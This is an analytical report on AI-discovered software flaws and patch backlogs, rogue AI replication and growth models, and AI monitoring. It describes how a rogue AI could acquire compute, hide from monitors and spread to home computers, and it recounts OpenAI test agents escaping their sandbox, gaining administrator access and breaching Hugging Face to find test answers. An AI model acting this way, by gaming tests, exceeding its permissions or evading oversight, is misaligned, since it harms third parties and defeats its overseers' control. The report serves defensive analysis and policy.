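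Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model produced 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By May 22, work on the serious ones had got this far:

| Stage | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
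| Patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the checking of the model's findings. Of the flaws they checked, 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were both real and serious. The human work caused the delays. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. It sent about 175 of the 530 reports unchecked because maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

Maintainers are the programmers, often volunteers, who look after open-source projects. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Better information about the flaws in their software had become a burden because they couldn't act on it.

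Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This probably understates the delay, since the average covers only completed patches and six sevenths of the reported flaws were still unpatched.

### Owners who repair their own code

Organisations that controlled their own code did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and proposes repairs, and customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

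These customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so repair depended more on who owned the code than on the strength of the model. A company can tell its own engineers to accept a patch, while an outsider who finds a flaw in open-source software has to write a careful report, keep it confidential and wait for a volunteer. However, Mozilla's figure and the one for Claude Security don't include how many known flaws remained, so they measure the speed of repair but not the share of flaws repaired.

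Large software companies are also releasing more patches. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. This eightfold rise is strong evidence that repair can grow quickly where one company has the staff and authority to do it. But Microsoft's customers still have to install the update, and their IT departments have not grown at the same rate.

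A rogue AI trying to escape from a developer's data centre would encounter both kinds of software. Anthropic notes that the open-source projects it searched underpin much of its own infrastructure and much of the internet. One flaw the model found, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have patched it. Even a developer that repairs every flaw in its own code depends on volunteers to patch the open-source code beneath it, unless it pays somebody to do that too.

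### Why the counts disagree

In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. A month earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source searches through October.

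Both sets of numbers can be right because they cover different software. Partners found most of the 129,000 flaws in their own products, and Anthropic got the figure from a survey that only some partners answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check this because the partners don't publish what they find. A "verified" flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily repaired.

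The open-source figures are easier to check because Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard. Its November 2 edition lists 37,966 candidates, the same total that VulnCheck gives. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Anthropic's models produced, before anyone has examined them. By then, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, which fits the 5,500 reported in October. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, who had patched 629 of the flaws.

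The dashboard therefore shows nearly three times as many patches as VulnCheck's count of fixes. VulnCheck used Anthropic's ledger, which first lists each flaw as a hash, a string of characters that hides the details but lets anyone verify them later. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German site about AI, the dashboard's 629 patched flaws include the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger names a project only after the confidentiality period ends. VulnCheck's researcher could count the projects behind the fixed entries, so the ledger probably marks flaws as fixed only if their details are already public, which would leave out recent patches.

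The choice of numerator and denominator changes the result about twentyfold:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed in the ledger, out of all candidates | 0.6% |
| Patched, out of all candidates | 1.7% |
| Patched, out of flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |

The last figure is the fairest measure of how maintainers are coping, because they can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. But the threat from a rogue AI searching the same code depends on how many real flaws remain, reported or not, and most of the candidates have had no human review.

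In another criticism, VulnCheck misinterpreted the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the rise as proof that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, did identify 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which gives the underlying worry some support.

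The true number of fixes is higher than any of these counts. Maintainers often patch a flaw without publishing a notice, so Anthropic has to search for the patch with Claude. The dashboard also omits what partners repair in their own products. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a repair, whether or not anybody has installed it. Both companies also have something to sell. VulnCheck ended its assessment with an advertisement for its products, and Anthropic earns money from the models it praises.

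VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. This reasonably challenges the idea that every flaw found by AI is a serious threat. But it is poor evidence about whether the programme works, because the number would also be low if defenders were finding flaws first and repairing them in time. All 442 have public entries in the standard catalogue, so they don't include unreported flaws that a rogue AI might find for itself.

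### Reports that nobody has checked

By October, checking had become the slowest part of Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company so introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that searches a project's code and lets the maintainers judge the results. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

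This moves the work from a queue at Anthropic to people who have less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He judged that 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were real but of low severity. The other 9 still needed assessment.

More than half of those reports were wrong, while Anthropic gives a rate of 94.2% real flaws. The gap is only limited evidence against Anthropic's rate, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and curl may be unusual. Security researchers have studied curl closely for years, so it may have few real flaws left. But the firms also count a flaw as real even if the maintainer would never bother to fix it, so their rate overstates how useful the reports are.

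Severity ratings are another source of wasted effort. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A maintainer with time for one repair a week needs to know which flaw is worst, and a list that marks nearly everything urgent doesn't help much.

Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what its maintainers called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This is a sensible way to spare an overworked team from handling reports confidentially, but it slightly reduces the defenders' lead because attackers can now read about these flaws at the same time as the maintainers.

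Careful checking can raise the repair rate. KIberblick runs its own much smaller search, which reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one and attaching a demonstration. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures come from KIberblick's description of its own product, and 120 flaws is far fewer than 5,087, but the result suggests that maintainers will repair most of the flaws reported to them if the reports are good and there aren't too many.

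### Hours to attack, months to install

The Firefox tests showed that AI models can turn a published fix into an attack. Google reported in November that hackers now use AI this way too, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, relays Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview built attacks on newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the core of Windows within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

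Attackers had been getting faster long before this. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's security company Mandiant, reported that the average time between the release of a patch and the exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October 2026 headline in Poireault's magazine.

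Suppose one organisation takes 55 days to install a patch and another takes 3. When attackers needed 63 days, both were usually safe. When attackers needed 5 days, the slow organisation was exposed for 50 days and the fast one was still safe. If attackers need only 5 hours, the slow organisation is exposed for almost 55 days, which is hardly worse than before, but the fast one is now exposed for nearly 3. The latest acceleration does the most new harm to well-run organisations, such as AI developers, that used to stay safe by patching promptly.

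Lower prices also make more flaws worth attacking. When a working exploit took weeks of a specialist's time, attackers ignored most published flaws. At $2,000 per exploit, they can afford to try many more, including flaws in programs that only a few targets use.

By industry custom, someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it confidential for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch is released if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Anthropic follows the same rule. The 45 days protect users less if anyone with a good model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch on the day it comes out. Anthropic advises releasing and installing patches faster, and using protections that don't depend on a single patch, such as requiring proof of identity beyond a password.

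### The price of hurrying

Installing patches faster has its own dangers, because a bad update can stop a system as effectively as an attack. In November 2026 a series of failures hit American companies and government agencies within a week:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
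| November 13 | The air traffic authority's network, which grounded flights for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| November 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patches |

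The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a connection between the failures. The best evidence for a link to AI concerns the NSA. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and the authorities called for urgent updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after patching, and that this was what happened at the NSA.

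The evidence that hurried repairs caused the banks' failures is weaker. Stanciuc cites a *Washington Sun* report, based on three anonymous sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that hurried repairs of AI-found flaws had overwhelmed their systems. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also attributes some of the failures to such patches. But JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft denied that AI or AI agents had caused its outage and didn't explain what its network fix was for. No public evidence links the grounded flights to patching.

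The failures can be unconnected and still arise in similar circumstances. Ten hospitals that rush the same kind of repair may each break a different machine. Hale (2026) reported in *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expects more outages.

An attacker doesn't face this trade-off. If an attempted break-in crashes the target, the attacker tries something else, but a bank that crashes its own payment system causes the same harm an attacker might. Defenders therefore have good reason to test every patch before installing it, which lengthens the repair lag. After a week like that one, many managers will probably want more testing. AI could shorten the tests, but it can't easily reproduce the ten years of old equipment and undocumented connections that cause many of the surprises.

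### How long the backlog might last

Anthropic expects the danger to pass once developers can use its models to catch flaws before releasing their software. In May, the company also expected the number of patches to rise soon, since most maintainers were still within their 90 days.

That expectation can now be tested. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all grades and maintainers had patched 97. By early September the 90 days had run out for all of those reports, and the dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if all 421 belonged to the May group, nearly three quarters of that group had no known patch. Anthropic had sent many of these reports unchecked, so some needed no repair. If a third were mistaken or duplicates, about 60% of the rest would still have been waiting for a patch.

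The later editions of the dashboard show the gap widening:

| Date | Candidates | Patched | New candidates per new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | |
| Early September | 26,153 | 421 | 10 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 629 | 57 |

Between September and November the models added candidates far faster than over the summer, but patches still arrived at about three or four a day. Some patches for the autumn's flaws will come later, and many candidates will turn out not to be real flaws. Still, the steady pace looks much more like a fixed repair capacity than one that grows with discovery. At the average rate since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the reported flaws that were still open on November 2, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

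Only 12% of the flaws reported in open-source software have been patched. That is close to the variant of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model in which defenders repair a tenth of what they find and equal gains for both sides help the attacker. Mozilla's record is closer to full repair. The same fall in the price of inference could therefore make one program safe and another more dangerous, depending on who is responsible for fixing it.

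Automated repair is the most plausible way to close the gap. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that OSS Scanner sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report, as Claude Security already did for companies. In August, Anthropic added its stronger Mythos 5 model to Claude Security and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, almost nine times its original donation (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It is too early to say how much OSS Scanner has helped, because it was less than a month old when Anthropic last updated the dashboard, and the dashboard doesn't show how many patches began as AI proposals.

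Automated repair may be less effective than automated search. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. AI-written patches can also introduce new security risks, according to work by the companies 1Password and Veracode that The Hacker News cites. Rerunning the attack shows whether a patch closes the flaw, but not whether it breaks something users rely on, so somebody who knows the program usually has to read the patch.

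Writing the patch is also only part of the lag. Suppose a repair takes 90 days: 30 to confirm and report the flaw, 14 to write the patch and 46 to install it everywhere. Writing the patch ten times faster would save less than 13 days. To bring the total down to 9 days, defenders would have to speed up every step tenfold, including approvals, testing and getting updates onto old machines whose owners don't install them at all.

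The evidence doesn't show that these limits are permanent. Companies could pay maintainers, and software could install its own updates, as browsers already do. If AI patches became reliable enough, maintainers might accept routine ones without reading them closely. The main constraint would then be trust rather than labour, because a rogue AI that wrote patches for millions of machines could add flaws instead of searching for them.

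The backlog is also dangerous in itself. According to Anthropic's dashboard, the company or its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. The public ledger shows only hashes for these, a sensible precaution against outside attackers. But the details have to be stored somewhere, and Anthropic's own models found the flaws. A rogue AI with access to those records would start with a stock of confirmed flaws that no maintainer knew about, without spending any of its own inference to find them.

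## A rogue AI population on rented or stolen chips

A rogue AI that gets out of its developer's data centre needs other computers to run on. In July 2023, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, described how such an AI might get them. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises the scenario, in which a model makes money through freelance work or cybercrime, spends it on computing power and uses that to run copies of itself. The copies adapt to obstacles and earn money too, so the population can keep growing without human help.

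Some of these steps no longer look difficult. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that frontier agents have already tried to copy themselves out of controlled test environments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that an AI would need to be able to complete tasks that take people weeks in order to replicate. At the time, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people a little over two hours. By mid-2026, METR was reporting that agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check.

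Whether AI models can earn money is harder to check, and earning it seems to be much harder for them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in four attempts.

### Small deployments inside AI companies

An AI that stays inside its developer's network doesn't have to earn money, because somebody else already pays for the chips. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies use and monitor them.

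METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They probably couldn't have kept it going. According to the report, they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or protected one from a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The most detailed evidence comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. He found that a model could start enough cloud computing, unnoticed, to run about one copy of a frontier model. But he thought it would have to take many actions to achieve anything with that computing, and that the company would catch it within days, or weeks at most. The best internal models were also bad at planning such operations. Given 16 strategies that would have worked against Anthropic's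 monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, they could barely tell which would work.

METR disclosed limits to its assessment. Any company could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend. The finding is also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Agents often cheated or exceeded their permissions to finish a task, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

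Rein found that a certain amount of hardware could be used unnoticed. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same cloud job can run ten copies instead of one for the same bill. Ten copies would leave more traces in the company's logs, so they might be noticed sooner. But a control that tracks only spending would not detect the extra copies.

### Ten times the copies at the same ratio

Suppose a rogue AI outside its developer's control has 10,000 chips, defenders have 10 million, and each copy of a model needs 8 chips. The rogue AI can then run 1,250 copies and the defenders can run 1.25 million. If inference becomes ten times more efficient for both sides, the ratio stays at 1 to 1,000, but the rogue AI can run 12,500 copies, enough for a harmful task that needs 5,000.

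The figure of 5,000 is only a placeholder. One of the few real figures comes from the Hugging Face intrusion. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony by METR's president that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in, though fewer might have been enough.

Many tasks don't need a fixed number of copies at all, since a smaller group can do the same work more slowly. If the task takes 5,000 copy-months of work, 1,250 copies can finish it in four months, provided that nobody stops them first. The number of copies then matters because of the time it saves. Suppose that defenders originally take 60 days to find the rogue AI and shut it down:

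| | Rogue copies | Time to finish the task | Time to shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 1,250 | 120 days | 60 days | Defenders stop it |
| Tenfold gain, shutdown no faster | 12,500 | 12 days | 60 days | Task succeeds |
| Tenfold gain, shutdown ten times faster | 12,500 | 12 days | 6 days | Defenders stop it |
| Tenfold gain, 20 of the 60 days can't be shortened | 12,500 | 12 days | 24 days | Task succeeds |

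In the third row, every part of the defence speeds up as much as the attack does, so the gains cancel. The fourth row is more realistic, because AI can read logs faster, but a hosting company still has to answer its messages, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough, and a court may have to issue an order.

Defenders who had reached saturation would still block the task, no matter how many copies the rogue AI ran. Their numbers also help if both sides must bid for the same thing, such as chips, but help much less if the rogue AI can choose among thousands of poorly protected targets.

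Finding only some of the rogue AI's sites may not be enough either, and each gain in efficiency raises the share that defenders must find. Suppose the AI has spread its 10,000 chips evenly over 100 sites and needs 5,000 copies for its task. Before any gain, it could not run that many even with every site. After a tenfold gain, each site runs 125 copies and 40 sites are enough, so defenders have to close 61 to prevent the task. After a twentyfold gain, 20 sites are enough and defenders have to close 81.

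### What makes a population grow

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models the growth of such a population. Its basic unit is a model together with the memory, tools and computing power it needs to set up further units. In each period, every unit makes κ attempts to add another, each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a fraction μ of the existing units is lost. For N units, the expected change is

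change per period = (κq − μ) × N

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. With two attempts a month and monthly losses of 10%, it grows only if more than 5% of attempts succeed. If 8% succeed, the population grows by 6% a month. If defenders then raise monthly losses to 20%, it shrinks by 4% a month.

Whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size, N. A thousand independent units gain ten times as many new units as a hundred do, and also lose ten times as many, so the model has no critical population size. Running more copies doesn't by itself improve the growth rate of this kind of rogue AI.

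The paper finds that collaboration creates a population threshold for takeoff. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of attempts succeed in a population below 5,000, but 8% succeed in a larger one because its members can specialise and share what they learn. If each member still makes two attempts a month and 10% of the population is lost each month, a population of 1,250 shrinks by 2% a month, while one of 12,500 grows by 6%. A tenfold gain in inference efficiency could raise the rogue AI's population from 1,250 to 12,500 on the same 10,000 chips. The defenders' tenfold gain would prevent this growth only if they used it to lower the success rate or raise the losses.

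A rogue AI that rents its chips also has to pay for growth. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, a copy on 8 chips costs about $11,500 a month. If each copy earns only $3,000 a month, the population loses money and can't keep running once its savings run out. If cheaper inference lets the same copy run on a tenth of the hardware, it costs about $1,150 a month, so the population can support itself and spend the remaining $1,850 per copy on more copies.

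However, honest AI agents also become cheaper to run, so customers will pay less for the same freelance work. If the copy's earnings also fall by a factor of ten, to $300 a month, it loses money again. Competition would therefore help the defenders without anybody intending it. But it does little to reduce income from fraud and theft, which depends on how much money the victims have and how well they protect it.

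### Hardware outside the data centres

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, which makes them easier for governments to track. Barnett warns that this could mislead governments, because even if they can track a large share of the world's chips, the rest may be enough to do serious harm. The warning is about secret training runs, but it applies even more strongly to inference, which needs far fewer chips in one place.

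Smaller models also let a rogue AI use machines that it couldn't use before. Suppose it could get into 50,000 home computers with good graphics cards. If each copy needs 8 data-centre chips, these computers add nothing. If an equally capable model fits on a single chip or graphics card, the rogue AI can run 10,000 copies on its data-centre chips and 50,000 on the home computers, 48 times as many as before. The defenders' 10 million chips can run 10 million copies, only 8 times as many as before, so their advantage falls from 1,000:1 to about 167:1.

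Defenders have little reason to use home computers, because they already have better chips in buildings with reliable power and fast connections. Home computers are attractive to a rogue AI because they are scattered and their owners rarely check what is running on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) contrasts an optimistic case, in which authorities find a rogue AI in a few data centres and switch them off, with a much harder one in which it has spread to personal computers.

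A model's size also affects how fast it can spread. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which would take around 22 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. A 32-gigabyte model, which would fill the memory of one high-end gaming card, would take about 43 minutes.

The example exaggerates the rogue AI's gain in some respects. People turn their computers off, play games on them and notice when they slow down. If the 50,000 machines were available only a quarter of the time, the defenders' advantage would be about 444 to 1. Home connections are also too slow for copies that need to exchange a lot of data. A model small enough for a gaming card is months or more behind the frontier, so each copy would face stronger opponents. These drawbacks matter least for work that many copies can do separately, such as sending fraudulent messages.

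### Acting before anyone knows

A rogue AI can put all its capacity into growth from the first day, while its opponents can't do anything specific about it until they learn it exists. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI inside a large laboratory that obtains extra computing power over several weeks through legitimate-looking requests, and copies itself to outside cloud services. By the time researchers notice the unusual resource use and try to isolate the AI, several outside copies are already running.

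Until someone notices the rogue population, the ratio of 1 to 1,000 overstates the defence, because most of the 1.25 million defending copies are doing routine security work elsewhere. If the rogue population doubles every month and nobody notices for four months, 1,250 copies become 20,000. Cheaper inference doesn't help defenders respond during this time unless they use some of the gain to look for threats they have no particular reason to suspect.

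Defenders would probably get some help from the rogue AI's mistakes. In October, Rein (2026) wrote in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But he warned that this evidence is useful only if the agent can't tamper with the systems that record it.

Hiding also slows a rogue AI's growth, because it has to rent fewer chips, attempt fewer break-ins and turn down profitable work that would attract attention. In the growth model, a conspicuous population that makes two attempts a month, succeeds in 8% of them and loses 20% of its units shrinks by 4% a month. A cautious one might make an attempt only every other month and lose only 3% of its units a month. It would then grow by 1% a month and take nearly six years to double. Defenders therefore gain a great deal by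 forcing a rogue AI to be this careful, even if they never find it.

A small hidden population can still be dangerous later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that replication creates evolutionary pressure, since the copies that are best at evading detection or earning money will outnumber the rest. A crackdown that removes nine copies in ten would mostly leave the ones that are hardest to find. The survivors might also stay inactive for a while. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a rogue AI would probably keep quiet after authorities disabled infrastructure to contain it, which would make it tempting to switch everything back on. Replacing the hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but according to the paper, probably nobody would pay for this unless the damage had been close to existential.

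### Cutting off chips, payments and hosting

Threats may not deter a rogue AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force could lose their effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an AI that pays for its own operation and treats the loss of any host as a routine expense.

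If defenders can stop the AI from buying things, they don't have to deter it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. In the growth model, each check would make attempts to add a unit fail more often. Cutting off stolen accounts and suspicious customers would increase the loss of existing units.

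Governments and companies would have to do all this in time, and not everyone will want to help. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, imagines that a capable open-weight model starts a wave of rogue AIs in mid-2026. Their numbers grow exponentially before governments can respond, reaching about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. One cloud provider discovers that a powerful AI is renting its machines but doesn't report it, because the authorities would probably confiscate the model without compensation. Somebody at the company copies the model and sells access to it. New identity checks slow the rogue AIs down, but many get past them by hacking, paying or deceiving people.

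November 2026 has passed and no such population has come to light. That counts against the scenario's dates, though a well-hidden population would also have gone unnoticed. The part about the cloud provider remains plausible regardless of the date, because it requires only one business among thousands to put its own income first. A commenter on the scenario argues that the population could never exceed a few million, because the model is too large for the available hardware. This repeats the scarcity argument, and smaller models would raise the limit.

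In the scenario, the rogue AIs remain much weaker than the laboratories' own models, which is probably the defenders' most dependable advantage after an escape. Counting copies misses this advantage, because one copy of a new model might be worth many copies of a year-old one in a direct contest. Stronger models help defenders find intruders and design defences, but a hosting company may still refuse to cooperate.

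Some proposals would use AI to attack the rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses two ideas from a 2025 report by Vermeer. A "hunter/killer" AI would search computers for the rogue AI and delete it, and "digital vermin" would multiply quickly to use up the computing resources the rogue AI would otherwise use. Cheaper inference would make both easier to run. But to be effective, the hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Defenders would then be releasing a second AI they might not be able to stop, assuming it was loyal. Vermeer was also unsure whether the vermin could compete with a rogue AI.

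Deciding in advance who will act is a safer way to prepare. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends trained teams with resources already in place. In the earlier example, such a team could cut some of the 20 days that faster AI could not.

### When the two sides grow at different rates

The symmetry argument assumes that both populations grow by the same factor. If the rogue population grows by a factor of a each year and the defenders' by a factor of b, then after t years

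rogue copies / defending copies = (1 / 1,000) × (a / b)^t

Suppose the defenders' capacity grows tenfold a year, threefold from better algorithms and the rest from new chips. They start with 1.25 million copies and have 125 million after two years. The rogue AI starts with 1,250:

| Rogue AI's situation | Growth a year | Copies after two years | Defending copies per rogue copy | Reaches 5,000 copies |
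|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders remove copies faster than it adds them | Halves | About 310 | 400,000 | Never |
| Keeps its chips but gets no more | 3-fold | 11,250 | About 11,000 | After 15 months |
| Grows as fast as the defenders | 10-fold | 125,000 | 1,000 | After 7 months |
| Gets ten times as many chips each year | 30-fold | 1.1 million | About 110 | After 5 months |

The ratio stays at 1 to 1,000 only in the third row. With thirtyfold growth, the rogue AI would still need more than six years to catch up with the defenders, and it probably couldn't keep growing that fast. It would have a million chips after two years, which would be very hard to hide, and 100 million after four.

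The second row is more troubling because it assumes that the defenders have achieved much of what they intended. They have cut off the supply of new chips, and their advantage has grown elevenfold in two years. The rogue AI still passes 5,000 copies after 15 months, because better algorithms let it run more and more copies on the chips it already has. If 5,000 copies were enough for a takeover, cutting off new chips would only delay it, and defenders would have to find the existing chips within those 15 months.

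## Monitoring AI agents with AI, and the Hugging Face intrusion

A rogue AI is easiest to stop while it still runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can read everything it writes. No company has enough staff to read it all, so developers use AI monitors, which check what other AI agents write and do, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. Cheaper inference lowers the cost of running monitors, but it also gives them more to read.

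### Five days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack flawed software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them got online anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke into its systems to look for them. They were only trying to pass the test, but they were acting against OpenAI's wishes and outside its control.

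When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. The agents had entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

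Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the incident, shows 17,613 actions between early on July 9 and the afternoon of July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on July 11, the busiest day. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. But the agents could replace a failed approach almost immediately, and the failures left defenders with more evidence to sort through.

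An AI system detected the intrusion first. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security signals, and several signals taken together revealed the agents. Each of the early probes had been too minor to escalate, according to SANS, which trains security professionals.

The agents were still faster than the response. According to OpenAI, they first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday, July 11, and had administrator-level access across several clusters less than 13 hours later. The last action Hugging Face could recover came on Monday, about 46 hours after that first command. By Thursday the company had closed the original flaws and rebuilt the affected machines, but it was still replacing passwords and keys. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend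 had delayed its response.

AI helped most with working out what had happened. Hugging Face says its analysis agents reconstructed the attack from the logs in hours, a task that usually takes days. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Siddik (2026) warns that accounts like this "do not establish a measured advantage for either offense or defense". Nobody did the same reconstruction by hand for comparison, and researchers have no common measure of how fast attackers and defenders work. The analysis came too late to prevent the break-in, but it helped the company identify which passwords and keys to replace.

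### Alarms that people had already seen

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the shared server crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on July 7. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

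OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public. In the meantime, agents had also broken into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. More inference would not have helped with the June alarm, because people had read it and decided to let the run continue.

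AI monitoring might have helped in July. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Someone would also have had to take the alert more seriously than the one in June.

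### The cost of watching

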